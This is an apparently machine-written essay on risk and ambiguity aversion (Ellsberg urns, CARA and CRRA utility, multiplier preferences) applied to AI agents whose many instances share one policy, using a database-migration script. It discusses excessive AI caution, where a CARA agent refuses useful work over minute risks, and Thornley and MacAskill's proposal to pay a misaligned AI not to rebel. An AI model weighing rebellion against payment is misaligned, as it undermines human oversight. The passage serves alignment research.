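Suppose the unknown fact favours f. Start with two draws of g, and replace first one and then the other with a draw of f. Each replacement adds expected utility, but the second adds less than the first because the total already tends to be higher. One draw of each is therefore worth more than the average of two draws of f and two draws of g. If the fact favours g, the same argument works with the bets swapped, and averaging over all possibilities gives the theorem.

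You can check the size of the effect for the urns. At a given mix p, betting on the same colour in both draws gives less expected utility, averaged over the two colours, than betting on each colour once. The difference is half of (2p − 1)² × [2u(100) − u(0) − u(200)]. The average of (2p − 1)² under the uniform prior is 1/3, and a fair coin assigns different colours to the two draws half the time. Multiplying 1/2 by 1/3 by 1/2 gives the 1/12 from the first calculation.

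The proof depends on this condition. If f were merely safer than g, replacing a draw of g with one of f would help some agents and hurt others. Halevy and Feltkamp give an example of a risk-averse agent that then dislikes the mixture.

### When the second draw is only a possibility

An agent can prefer the mixture without being sure that there will be more than one draw. Halevy and Feltkamp's corollary adds the assumption that the agent is also indifferent between f and g as single bets. The agent then prefers the mixture at any positive probability of a second draw, because the mixture is better if there are two draws and the choice makes no difference to the agent if there is only one.

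But even a slight preference breaks a tie, and the agent's preference for the known urn weakens as a second draw becomes less likely. The agent with square-root utility gives up about 3.4 percentage points per draw to avoid the unknown urn when it is sure of two draws. At a 10% chance of a second draw it gives up about half a point, and at 1% about a twentieth of a point. At either of these lower chances, it would switch to the unknown urn if you replaced a single red ball in the known one with a black ball.

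So the corollary explains the direction of people's choices better than their strength. For it to explain why someone would give up several percentage points to avoid the unknown urn, that person would have to think further draws quite likely or expect many of them.

### From draws to deployed instances

In the database example, the fault in the script plays the part of the urn's mix, and each deployed instance is a draw.

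| Urn experiment | Database example |
|---|---|
| The mix of balls in the urn | Whether the script has a fault |
| One draw | One deployed instance |
| A single bet that covers all the draws | One policy for all the instances |
| Total winnings | The aggregate |

Test instances correspond to draws that pay nothing.

The script is an extreme sort of urn, in which the balls are all winning ones with probability 0.9 and all losing ones with probability 0.1. Once you know the fault is there, luck no longer varies from customer to customer, so nothing averages out. Given the odds for each customer separately, no other arrangement of the outcomes is riskier, and every risk-averse agent ranks this one last. In general, if you fix the odds of each part of a sum, the sum is riskiest when all the parts rise and fall together, a result for which *Sharp convex bounds on the aggregate sums* (Yin and Zhu,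 2016) gives a new proof.

The urn comparison is complete if the company can choose between its existing script and a second one. The second script is sound, but on each database it has an independent 10% chance of hitting a hardware error that does the same damage as a fault. With either script, a customer gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1, so a customer who cares only about their own database has no reason to prefer either script.

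Over 100 customers, both scripts produce 70 on average. The first has a standard deviation of 90 and loses 200 one time in ten. The second has a standard deviation of 9, and its chance of an overall loss is less than one in a billion. An agent with even slightly concave utility over the total prefers the second, even if it has no doubt about the 10% figure.

Real deployments usually fall between these extremes. A fault might damage only databases of a certain age, or damage each one with some probability. The preference for independent risks doesn't require perfect correlation. In the two-draw experiment, Halevy and Feltkamp show that positive correlation between the mixes of two separate unknown urns is enough. *The binomial distribution maximises entropy among sums of negatively related indicators* (2026) includes a similar result for any number of yes-or-no outcomes with the same odds.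 If the outcomes are positively related, which roughly means that one success never makes the others less likely, their total is at least as spread out as it would be if they were independent.

Halevy and Feltkamp's theorem doesn't carry over to the database agent's choice. They compare known odds with unknown odds at the same average payoff, or start from an agent that is already indifferent. The database agent chooses between running the script, worth 70 on average, and leaving the databases alone, worth 0 for certain. The wider spread counts against the script, but the higher average counts in its favour, and the theorem doesn't determine which matters more.

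Whether the agent leaves the databases alone depends on how concave its utility function is. With u(0) = 0, it leaves them alone only if it considers a loss of 200 more than nine times as bad as a gain of 100 is good. A risk-neutral agent considers the loss twice as bad. Many agents between these two figures would choose the script with independent errors over the script with the possible fault, but would run the script with the possible fault rather than do nothing. A developer watching such an agent would see only the bold action, even though the agent is cautious in Halevy and Feltkamp's sense.

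Whether a rollout is one large bet also depends on how quickly damage shows up and whether anyone is looking for it. Halevy and Feltkamp note that someone who sets a policy for repeated draws can't learn from one draw to the next or alternate between colours. If all the instances run the script at the same moment, the company can't learn between runs either. If they run it one after another and somebody checks the results, that person will find the fault after the first few deleted records, and the company can stop before it reaches all 100 customers, so much less than the full −200 is at stake.

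### Is it a mistake to treat one draw as many?

An obvious objection to this account of Ellsberg's experiment is that he offered a bet on one ball, so anyone who evaluates it as a bet on two, or a hundred, has misunderstood the question.

Schneeweiss argues that people are risk-averse and have ordinary priors, but "subconsciously and erroneously" think of repeated draws. He admits that this replaces one departure from rational choice with another. Halevy and Feltkamp also allow that applying the rule to a single draw may be bounded rationality or plain error, but they claim that the rule is a good one for the situations people normally meet, an idea that Robert Aumann called rule rationality. People who turn down low offers from a stranger they will never see again may be following a rule of this sort, because refusing such offers benefits them when others can learn of their reputation.

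Both papers argue that bundles of related risks are common in ordinary life. Halevy and Feltkamp's example is buying a used car. With one decision, the buyer takes on the cost of repairs to the gearbox, the engine and every other part, and the chance that each part fails depends on how previous owners treated the car.

Schneeweiss considers an investor choosing between two firms. An established firm's profits vary from year to year around a known average. A new firm will make the same profit every year, but nobody knows how much. Both firms have the same expected profit, and the uncertainty about the new firm's profit is smaller than the yearly variation at the old one. For a single year, a risk-averse investor should choose the new firm. Over many years, the old firm's good and bad years average out, while a poor profit at the new firm would recur every year, so the old firm becomes the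 better choice. Selling the new firm after a bad first year doesn't help much, because by then buyers have seen the same figures.

These examples make it plausible that people have such a rule, but they don't make the rule correct for one draw from one urn. An AI agent's situation differs because many instances act on the same policy. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes their decisions about how to respond as "more like *policies* than individual choices". It suggests imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message.

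That exercise is mostly about users' differing intentions, and much of that variation averages out like the luck of individual draws. Another passage, closer to the problem of a shared unknown, warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can be duplicated across conversations and become harder to correct. Schneeweiss has to call it an error when a person in a laboratory reasons as if there were many draws, but a Claude instance that takes the other instances into account is counting the draws correctly.

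The objection still applies when only one instance will ever depend on a particular unknown. For example, a script that a company wrote for one customer is a single draw. An agent that treated it as a bet on thousands of databases, because its decisions usually affect thousands, would make the mistake Schneeweiss attributes to people.

An instance may not know which case it is in. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to 100 customers getting the same script and a 90% chance to only one getting it. The expected aggregate from running the script is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 7.63, and 7 of that comes from the large rollout. This differs from the urn example, where a small chance of a second draw hardly affected the choice. Here it would be reasonable for the instance to decide largely as if the rollout were the large one, even though it probably isn't.

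## Choosing the utility function: how caution changes with the number of instances

For any number of instances N, a risk-averse agent leaves the databases alone only if it considers a loss of 2N more than nine times as bad as a gain of N is good. The utility function determines how that ratio changes as N grows, and for some functions it stays constant.

### Constant absolute risk aversion

A utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) if it has the form

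u(x) = −e^(−αx),

where α is a positive number that measures how risk-averse the agent is. Adding 1 to this function changes none of the agent's choices and makes its shape easier to describe. In the form 1 − e^(−αx), utility is 0 at x = 0, no gain can raise it above 1, and losses lower it without limit and ever faster. The word "constant" means that the agent's attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on what it already has.

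Take α = 0.1 and let all the instances run the script. The certainty equivalent of the rollout is

−10 × ln(0.9e^(−0.1N) + 0.1e^(0.2N)).

The table divides it by N. For comparison, the third column gives the same quantity for the second script from the previous section, whose errors occur independently in each database.

| Instances (N) | Value per instance, shared fault | Value per instance, independent errors | Highest chance of a shared fault the agent accepts |
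|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 19% |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 10.5% |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.66 | 9.0% |
| 100 | −1.77 | 0.66 | about 1 in 485 million |

For a single database, the agent is almost risk-neutral. It values the script at 0.66, close to the average of 0.7, and considers a loss of 2 about 2.3 times as bad as a gain of 1 is good. With ten instances (N = 10), it considers a loss of 20 about ten times as bad as a gain of 10 is good. This ratio is above the threshold of nine, so the agent turns cautious.

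Let y = e^(αN). The agent switches where it is indifferent between the two options, which happens when 0.9/y + 0.1y² = 1. Apart from y = 1, which means no instances, the only positive solution is y ≈ 2.54, so N ≈ 0.93/α. With α = 0.1 the switch comes just after 9.3 instances, and with α = 0.01 just after 93. Only the product of α and N matters, so a modeller can't call α = 0.1 mild or extreme without knowing the size of the rollout. That value makes little difference with five customers. With 100, the agent refuses the script unless a fault is less likely than a single ticket winning the jackpot in many national lotteries.

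Independent errors never make this agent cautious. The expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, so the certainty equivalents of independent bets simply add up. What counts for a CARA agent is how many instances depend on the *same* unknown. Suppose the company uses several scripts for its 100 customers, each with its own 10% chance of a fault:

| Number of scripts | Databases per script | Certainty equivalent of the whole rollout |
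|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 66 |
| 20 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | −7 |
| 1 | 100 | −177 |

The average is 70 in every row. If the company gained another thousand customers and gave each group of five its own script, the agent would still run every script.

### Utility that depends on shares of wealth

Economists more often assume constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which an agent judges a bet by the share of its wealth at stake. The logarithm is the best-known example. An agent with wealth 100 and logarithmic utility runs the script if

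0.9 × ln(100 + N) + 0.1 × ln(100 − 2N) > ln(100).

The agent accepts the bet up to N = 48 and rejects it at N = 49, when a fault would leave it with 2 units. With wealth 1,000, it accepts the bet until N = 486. In both cases, it accepts as long as the possible gain is less than about 48.6% of its wealth. A more risk-averse utility function from the same family, −1/wealth, lowers this threshold to 35%.

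The logarithmic agent's limit is 49 customers, against 10 for the CARA agent, because it starts out less risk-averse. Absolute risk aversion under logarithmic utility is 1 divided by wealth, so this agent starts at 0.01, a tenth of the CARA agent's level. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 has the same starting risk aversion and runs the script for up to 93 customers. The logarithmic agent turns cautious earlier than that because it becomes more risk-averse as it gets poorer.

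Someone who gives an AI agent a utility function of this sort has to decide what counts as the agent's wealth. This could be the value of the databases, of the company, or of everything the agent cares about. If wealth is set at a million, the agent is practically risk-neutral about any rollout discussed here, so the modeller's choice of baseline determines whether the agent is cautious.

Logarithmic utility also rules out any action that could reduce wealth to zero, however small the probability. With wealth 100 and 50 instances, a total failure leaves nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The agent would therefore refuse the script even if errors were independent, when the probability of all 50 databases failing together is only 10^(−50). This caution comes from the choice of function, not from a shared unknown.

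### A limit on the losses

Now suppose the company converts the databases one after another and stops after the tenth if something has gone wrong. A faulty script then loses at most 20, while a good script still gains N.

Nothing changes up to N = 10, so the CARA agent with α = 0.1 is still bold up to N = 9 and cautious at N = 10. But it becomes bold again at N = 13 and stays bold at every larger N. A loss of 20 lowers its utility by 6.39, so the 0.1 chance of a fault lowers its expected utility by 0.639. The possible gain raises its expected utility by 0.629 at N = 12, which is too little to offset the loss, and by 0.655 at N = 13, which is enough.

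The agent's caution depends on the exact limit. If the company stopped only when losses reached 24, the agent would be cautious at every N from 10 upwards, because even an unlimited gain can contribute no more than 0.9. For α = 0.1, this holds when the limit is above about 23.

Concavity alone therefore doesn't make caution grow with scale. When gains and losses both grow in proportion to N, as they do without the limit, it does guarantee the weaker result that an agent that refuses the bet at one N will refuse it at every larger N. This is because the average harm per unit lost can't fall as the loss grows, and the average benefit per unit gained can't rise as the gain grows.

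But a risk-averse agent may never refuse. A utility function that counts gains at face value and triples losses is concave, and an agent with this function values the script at 0.9N − 0.6N = 0.3N, so it runs the script for any number of customers. If the function multiplied losses by five instead, the agent would refuse even for one customer.

### Do many copies make an agent risk-neutral?

Several economists and philosophers have argued that repetition should make a risk-averse agent bolder, which sounds like the opposite of what the CARA agent does.

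The discussion goes back to *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), where Samuelson says he offered some colleagues a bet. They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One declined but said he would accept 100 such bets. His counter-offer was attractive, since 100 bets gain $5,000 on average and lose money only about 0.04% of the time.

Samuelson replied that an expected-utility maximiser can't consistently refuse one bet and accept 100 if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the tosses. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the agent would be better off without the last one. It should then drop the 99th for the same reason, and so on back to the first. A CARA agent that refuses the bet at one level of wealth refuses it at every level, because its wealth doesn't affect its choices.

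Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. Any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function would accept a hundred bets of $2 against $1 if the stakes were small enough for the function to be nearly linear. A hundred bets at the original stakes put a hundred times as much money at risk. Deploying more instances likewise adds risks rather than subdividing them.

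Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem too broadly, because an agent that would accept the bet when richer might reasonably refuse one bet but accept a long series of them. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) went further and argued that accepting long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility and quite usual.

Philosophers have since turned this into an objection to risk aversion itself. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, raises it against Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows an agent to give good outcomes less weight than their probabilities. Thoma argues that rational agents let their attitudes to long courses of action guide them, and that over a long course Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does.

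Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, considers choices by many agents instead of repeated choices over time. Under evidential decision theory, you should treat your choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If the universe contains very many agents like you who face similar moral decisions, choosing the risky option is evidence that a great many of them choose it too, so you should compare n risky options with n safe ones. If the risky options have a higher average, then by the law of large numbers their total is almost certain to be higher for a large enough n, so even a risk-averse agent should prefer them.

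Much of this applies more easily to an AI agent than to a person, because an AI agent's policy already covers all its instances. A person may doubt that their choice is any evidence about strangers in distant galaxies, or may fail to stick to a plan made years ago.

The argument still needs a suitable utility function. The main example in Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the certain cure until the choice is repeated more than 2,540 times. A CARA agent that prefers the certain cure once will prefer it however often the choice is repeated. Wilkinson also points out that agents with other utility functions can remain risk-averse about a decision whose stakes are high compared with everything else they face.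 A large rollout that depends on one script is such a decision.

A theorem of Wilkinson's can't be right as stated. It claims that every agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth agrees with a risk-neutral agent after enough independent repetitions. An agent with the utility function u(x) = x − e^(−x) is a counterexample, since its absolute risk aversion falls steadily as x rises. For N databases with independent errors, its expected utility is about 0.7N − 1.07^N if it runs the script and −1 if it leaves them alone, so it runs the script for up to 54 databases and refuses for any larger number. The proof treats the rare, terrible totals as negligible because their probability shrinks, but the disutility this agent assigns them grows faster than their probability falls.

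Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds something similar for CRRA agents. In one example, a person somewhat more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies needs wealth of at least $299 to accept Samuelson's bet once, $338 to accept it twice and $446 to accept it four times. Someone with $299 accepts one bet but refuses two. These calculations exclude offers that could wipe out a person's entire wealth. According to Whelan, Ross's result requires utility to be unbounded above and bounded below. CRRA functions at least as risk-averse as the logarithm are not bounded below.

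Rare events matter even more when gains and losses multiply instead of adding up, as they do for a long-term investor. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, study someone who chooses a plan once and lets it run. Under most CRRA functions, the best plan depends mainly on an untypical mix of good and bad years, even though, by the law of large numbers, the probability of that mix shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. For a strongly risk-averse investor, the mix has unusually many bad years.

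### Repetition without independence

The discussion so far has left out shared unknowns. If a single toss had settled all 100 of Samuelson's bets, his colleague would have had an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, and could not have sensibly appealed to the law of large numbers.

Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, considers a planner who follows Buchak's theory. The planner rejects a policy with an even chance of lowering total wellbeing by 1 unit or raising it by 2, because its value is −0.25. The planner accepts a bundle of three independent policies with the same odds, which is worth about 0.09. If the three succeed or fail together, the bundle is worth −0.75, exactly three times the value of one, and the planner rejects it. Stefánsson's real example of dependent policies is lifting Covid-19 restrictions in preschools and in high schools, since a bad result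 in one would make a bad result in the other more likely.

Wilkinson believes that the argument survives when outcomes are dependent. In 1927, Bernstein proved a version of the law of large numbers that allows some dependence, provided that the variance of each outcome is bounded and the correlation between two outcomes approaches zero as they get further apart in the sequence. Wilkinson finds both conditions plausible, because the outcome of your own choice should be weaker evidence about outcomes for agents further away in space and time.

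Assuming that correlations fade with distance is reasonable for luck with local causes, such as the weather or a hardware error. But some unknown facts are the same everywhere, such as whether P equals NP or what a mind needs in order to be conscious. If the bold action succeeds only under one answer to such a question, distance doesn't weaken the correlation. The correlation would have to fade for nearly all pairs of agents, but an infinite universe would contain infinitely many pairs whose outcomes depend on the same answer.

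As with the unknown urn, repetition then averages out only the local luck. The option with the highest overall average may still be the worst under some possible answers.

So the many-copies argument and the CARA calculation don't conflict. More copies can push some risk-averse agents towards risk neutrality when the copies' outcomes are independent, but when the outcomes depend on the same unknown, more copies only increase the total amount at stake.

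### Thornley and MacAskill's case for CARA

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose that companies should try to give AIs approximately CARA preferences over resources such as money and computing power, so that humans could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. In their standard example, an AI with α = 0.01 per dollar believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and that humans have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. A failed rebellion leaves it with nothing. A promised payment of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would bring it the whole universe.

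The sum is so small because CARA utility has a ceiling. Even the whole universe would give this AI at most 1 unit of utility, and $394 already gives it about 0.98. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and the payment would have to be about $3.94 million. Similarly, the database agent shows hardly any caution over one database and a great deal over 100.

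Their other reasons for choosing CARA over CRRA mostly come from a single property. A CARA agent makes the same choices whatever *independent* background risk it faces. Let B be everything else the agent cares about and X the bet in front of it. If the two are independent, then

E[e^(−α(X+B))] = E[e^(−αX)] × E[e^(−αB)].

The second factor is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best. Among expected-utility maximisers, only CARA and risk-neutral agents have this property. An AI with this property doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer, and a developer can tell whether a choice fits the intended preferences without knowing what else the AI owns or expects to receive.

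Background risk can change other agents' choices. Stefánsson's planner, for example, rejects an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2 when considering it alone, but accepts it after accounting for wide uncertainty about society's future wellbeing.

Thornley and MacAskill also argue that an AI is unlikely to reason its way out of CARA preferences, partly because the long-run and many-copies arguments don't affect them. This is correct for any finite number of independent repetitions. But Wilkinson gives another version of the argument, with infinitely many correlated agents, in which the risky options are certain to produce the better outcome and every sensible agent, including a CARA agent, must prefer them. A company's deployment is finite, so that version matters little for the database example, but it might matter for an AI that reasons about the whole universe.

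CARA can make an agent too cautious because utility falls faster and faster as losses grow. An agent that will not accept a 1 in 100 million chance of a fault in a script for 100 customers is of little use to the company. Thornley and MacAskill advise against combining CARA with the goal of simply maximising welfare, because the AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do a lot of good over a tiny added risk of something terrible.

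### Is the agent an instance or the weights?

People who talk about what "the AI" wants may mean one running instance or the weights, the numbers fixed by training that all its instances share. Thornley and MacAskill raise this distinction because it affects how much a company would have to pay for the AI's cooperation. If each instance cares as much about money going to other instances as about its own, the company can secure the cooperation of all of them by paying one about 10 cents a day. If instances care only about their own money, the company has to pay each one. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every instance because the sums are small.

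The answer matters much more in the database example. If each instance cares only about its own customer, it values the script at 0.66 whether there is one customer or 100, so every instance runs it. The company still faces a 10% chance of losing 200, but an agent takes this large correlated bet into account only if it values the total.

An instance can become cautious without valuing the total fully. Suppose it gives every other customer a fraction k of the weight it gives its own. Because the outcomes are perfectly correlated, it decides as if 1 + k(N − 1) databases were at stake, and with α = 0.1 it turns cautious when that number passes 9.3. With 100 instances, this happens when k exceeds about 8.4%, and with 1,000 instances, a k of less than 1% is enough.

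An agent's caution also depends on what it is risk-averse about. Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to be risk-averse about resources under their own control, but the total in the database example consists of consequences for customers. An AI could be risk-averse about its own resources without being risk-averse about those consequences. Thornley and MacAskill even suggest using this difference, by designing payments that make a risk-averse AI act risk-neutrally with its user's money, as hedge funds do with their traders. So a developer who trained an AI to be cautious about its own income couldn't assume that it would be cautious about a rollout.

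### Background risk that depends on the same unknown

Thornley and MacAskill say that CARA makes it unnecessary to know whether an AI counts other instances' resources as part of its own wealth. This follows from the property above only if those resources are independent of the outcome of the AI's choice. When both depend on the same unknown, the expectation no longer splits into two factors, and the other instances' resources affect the choice.

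Suppose the company's staff have already run a script on ten databases and nobody has seen the results. An agent that cares about the total and has α = 0.1 must decide whether to run its script on an eleventh. If the staff used a different script with unrelated faults, running the agent's script is worth 0.66 to it, the same as if the other ten databases didn't exist. If the staff used the same script, adding the eleventh database lowers the certainty equivalent of the total from −0.68 to −1.84. The agent then refuses, even though its script, the customer and the odds are the same in both cases.

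The background can also make an agent bolder. In the second case, the agent would pay more than the average benefit for a tool that recovers deleted records, because the tool is useful only if the script is faulty, which is when the other ten databases need it too. To predict what a CARA agent will do, a modeller can leave out everything unrelated to the bet, including the agent's wealth, but must include everything that depends on the same unknown, even things the agent can't control.

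## Computing the worst-case policy and when concave utility reproduces it

The maxmin agent in this comparison is risk-neutral about the total, so for each prior it needs only an average. If the chance of a fault is p, running the script for N customers yields on average

N × [(1 − p) × 1 − p × 2] = N × (1 − 3p).

Leaving the databases alone is worth 0 under every prior. Suppose the agent treats every p from 0.05 to 0.2 as possible. The average for running the script is lowest at p = 0.2, where it is 0.4N, so the agent runs it. If the range extends to 0.4, the lowest average is −0.2N, so the agent leaves the databases alone. The agent therefore runs the script exactly when the highest chance of a fault it considers possible is below 1/3.

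N multiplies the whole expression and can't change its sign, so a maxmin agent that runs the script for one customer also runs it for a million. The CARA agent with α = 0.1, by contrast, became cautious at the tenth database.

The lower end of the range does not affect this decision because a fault makes the bold action's outcome worse. It would matter for an action whose outcome is better when there is a fault, such as buying insurance.

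### Where the upper end comes from

The upper end of the range settles the decision, so a modeller should be able to explain where it came from. Suppose one of the company's last ten scripts had a fault. An exact 95% confidence interval for the fault rate then extends up to 45%, and an agent that uses this interval as its range refuses to run the script. If three of the last 30 scripts had a fault, the observed rate is the same, but the interval stops at 27% and the agent runs the script. A 99.9% interval for the same 30 scripts extends up to 39%, and the agent refuses again.

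The range therefore depends on the evidence and on how much certainty someone demands. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, makes the same point about maxmin in general. The set of priors depends on both what the agent knows and how much it dislikes uncertainty, so a wide set may reflect poor information, strong aversion to uncertainty, or both.

The set of probabilities could also come from disagreement among experts. Marinacci gives the example of two 70-year-old smokers, John and Lisa, who look up their chance of a heart attack within ten years on five medical websites. John's answers range from 25% to 53%, and Lisa's from 11% to 27%. If these were estimates of the chance that a script has a fault, a maxmin agent would refuse to run a script with John's estimates but would run one with Lisa's. Because the agent judges each script by its highest estimate, one more expert who put Lisa's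 figure at 40% would make it refuse the second script too, though the average of those estimates would rise only from about 19% to 23%.

At the extreme, the agent allows every probability from 0 to 1. It then compares actions by their worst possible outcomes and refuses any script that could conceivably have a fault.

### Pessimism at a price

Maxmin takes the worst case over some priors and ignores all others. A less abrupt rule would take the worst case over all priors, but penalize each one according to how far it is from the agent's best guess. With the right penalty, this rule is identical to CARA.

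Let P be the agent's prior and Q any other assignment of probabilities to the same states. The relative entropy of Q from P is

R(Q‖P) = sum over states of Q × ln(Q/P).

It is 0 if Q equals P and positive otherwise, and it grows as Q moves away from P. For any bet X with finitely many outcomes, the CARA certainty equivalent satisfies

−(1/α) × ln E_P[e^(−αX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/α) × R(Q‖P) }.

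The left side describes a risk-averse agent with one prior. The right side describes a risk-neutral agent that takes the worst case over all beliefs, after adding a penalty for distance from P.

To see why they are equal, build a belief Q* by multiplying the prior probability of each state by e^(−αX) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting Q* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every Q,

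E_Q[X] + (1/α) × R(Q‖P) = certainty equivalent + (1/α) × R(Q‖Q*).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q is Q*. The minimum is therefore the certainty equivalent, and Q* is the belief that attains it. Hansen and Sargent derive the same solution with calculus in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. Economists call the step from P to Q* exponential tilting, because it shifts probability towards states with low payoffs.

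In the ten-database example with α = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the fault's prior probability of 0.1 by e², giving 0.739, and the sound script's 0.9 by e^(−1), giving 0.331. After rescaling, the probability of a fault is 0.69. Under that belief, each database loses 1.07 on average. The relative entropy is 1.00, and dividing it by αN = 1 gives a penalty of 1.00 per database. Adding this to the average payoff gives −1.07 + 1.00 = −0.07, the same certainty equivalent per database as before.

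In general, if q is the chance of a fault under the alternative belief, the value per instance for N perfectly correlated instances is

min over q of { 1 − 3q + R(q‖0.1)/(αN) }.

As N grows, the charge for any given belief shrinks towards zero. The last column of this table gives the upper end of the range at which a maxmin agent would value the script equally:

| Instances (N) | Tilted chance of a fault | Average payoff under it | Penalty | Value per instance | Equivalent upper end for maxmin |
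|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −1.07 | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| 100 | almost 1 | −2.00 | 0.23 | −1.77 | 0.92 |

The tilted chance and the equivalent upper end are different numbers, though easy to confuse. With five instances, the tilted chance is almost 1/3, the point at which a maxmin agent would become indifferent, but the CARA agent still values the script at 0.40 because the penalty counts in its favour.

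You can think of the right side as a game against an opponent who picks the odds and incurs a penalty for changing them. When all the databases share one fault, the opponent can harm every customer by incurring a single penalty to make that fault more likely. When errors are independent, the opponent incurs a separate penalty for each database. The penalty per database and the tilted chance of an error, 0.13, then stay the same at any N. This is why the CARA agent with α = 0.1 never refused the script with independent errors.

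Hansen and Sargent proposed the rule on the right side in 2001 for policymakers who distrust their economic models, and economists call the resulting choices multiplier preferences. Hansen and Sargent write θ for the penalty on moving away from the best guess, so θ is 1/α here. A high θ means the agent trusts its best guess. They also studied a version with a fixed limit on relative entropy instead of a penalty, which is a case of maxmin. With a best guess of 0.1, the belief that a fault has probability 1/3 has a relative entropy of about 0.20. An agent whose limit is below that runs the script for any number of customers, because a larger rollout lowers the penalty per instance but doesn't change a fixed limit.

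In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2022), the penalty on models that depart from the agent's theories depends on experience. The agent keeps testing its theories against what has happened, and the penalty falls when they fit badly. If one of the theories is correct, the agent ends up maximising ordinary expected utility. If all of them are wrong, the result depends on how strict its tests are. A lenient agent still ends up with expected utility, and an overly demanding one with maxmin. An agent between these extremes keeps some distrust, with a finite penalty.

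### What choices reveal about the two descriptions

The identity raises the question of whether a CARA Bayesian and a risk-neutral agent with multiplier preferences differ at all. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) explains that the two would always make the same choices when betting only on unknowns like the fault.

A CARA Bayesian and an agent with multiplier preferences differ when some bets have agreed odds. Suppose a bet pays 10 or nothing on one draw from one of Ellsberg's urns. A CARA Bayesian with α = 0.1 values it at 3.80 for either urn. An agent with multiplier preferences, linear utility and θ = 10 also values the bet on the unknown urn at 3.80, but it trusts the agreed odds of the known urn and values that bet at 5. So even with a single draw, it prefers the known urn, as Ellsberg found people usually do. Strzalecki suggests using the gap between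 these two values to measure θ.

Strzalecki also proved that, in problems with at least three relevant states, relative entropy is the only penalty that makes the rule equivalent to expected utility with a transformed utility function, and that the transformation must be exponential. An agent with logarithmic utility may be as cautious as a CARA agent about a particular rollout, but no fixed penalty on beliefs reproduces all its choices.

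### When individual luck averages out

The second bridge doesn't require CARA. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule for agents that are unsure which odds apply but can still say how likely each possibility is. Let π be one possible set of odds and μ the agent's probabilities over these possibilities. An option f scores

E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

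The agent computes the expected utility of f under each π, applies φ to each result, and averages the transformed values with the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent is averse to ambiguity, meaning it dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot with π.

Suppose that each customer now gets a separate script, but one contractor wrote them all. Each script independently has a 5% chance of a fault if the contractor is careful and a 40% chance if the contractor is careless. The agent thinks there is a one in seven chance that the contractor is careless, so the overall chance of a fault in any one script is still 10%.

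With many customers, luck with individual scripts averages out. The total is then close to 0.85N if the contractor is careful and close to −0.2N if not. For a moderately risk-averse agent, the expected utility of running the scripts is therefore roughly

(6/7) × u(0.85N) + (1/7) × u(−0.2N).

This has the form of the smooth ambiguity model, where μ is the distribution over the shared unknown, the contractor. The average payoff per customer replaces E_π[u(f)], and φ(x) = u(Nx). An agent with a single prior and concave utility over the total payoff therefore behaves like an ambiguity-averse agent considering a single customer.

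For CARA the correspondence is exact at every N, provided that individual luck is independent once the odds are given. If x is the outcome for one customer, then

E[e^(−αX)] = E_μ[ (E_π[e^(−αx)])^N ].

Marinacci works out the smooth ambiguity model for an agent that has CARA utility with coefficient α towards known odds and β towards uncertainty about which odds apply. The formula is the same, with β/α in place of N. So a CARA agent deciding for 100 instances makes the same choice as a smooth-ambiguity agent deciding for one instance who is 100 times as averse to uncertainty about the odds as to risk.

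With α = 0.1, the value per instance is as follows:

| Instances (N) | One script for everyone | Separate scripts from one contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 | −0.07 | 0.56 |
| 100 | −1.77 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | −1.98 | −0.29 |
| Limit as N grows | −2 | −0.31 |

The agent still turns cautious with the contractor's scripts, but only at 63 customers instead of ten.

Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any model gives the right odds, and allow a separate penalty for each. CARA utility applies the same penalty to both, so the agent is cautious about the contractor and also, slightly, about its luck with each script. This is why the limit in the last row is −0.31 rather than −0.2, the average payoff with a careless contractor. With α = 0.01, the limit would be −0.21.

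### The worst state, not the edge of the set

In both columns of the table, the agent ends up planning for the worst case. Klibanoff and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. As aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the smooth model's choices approach those of a maxmin agent whose set contains every π that μ does not rule out.

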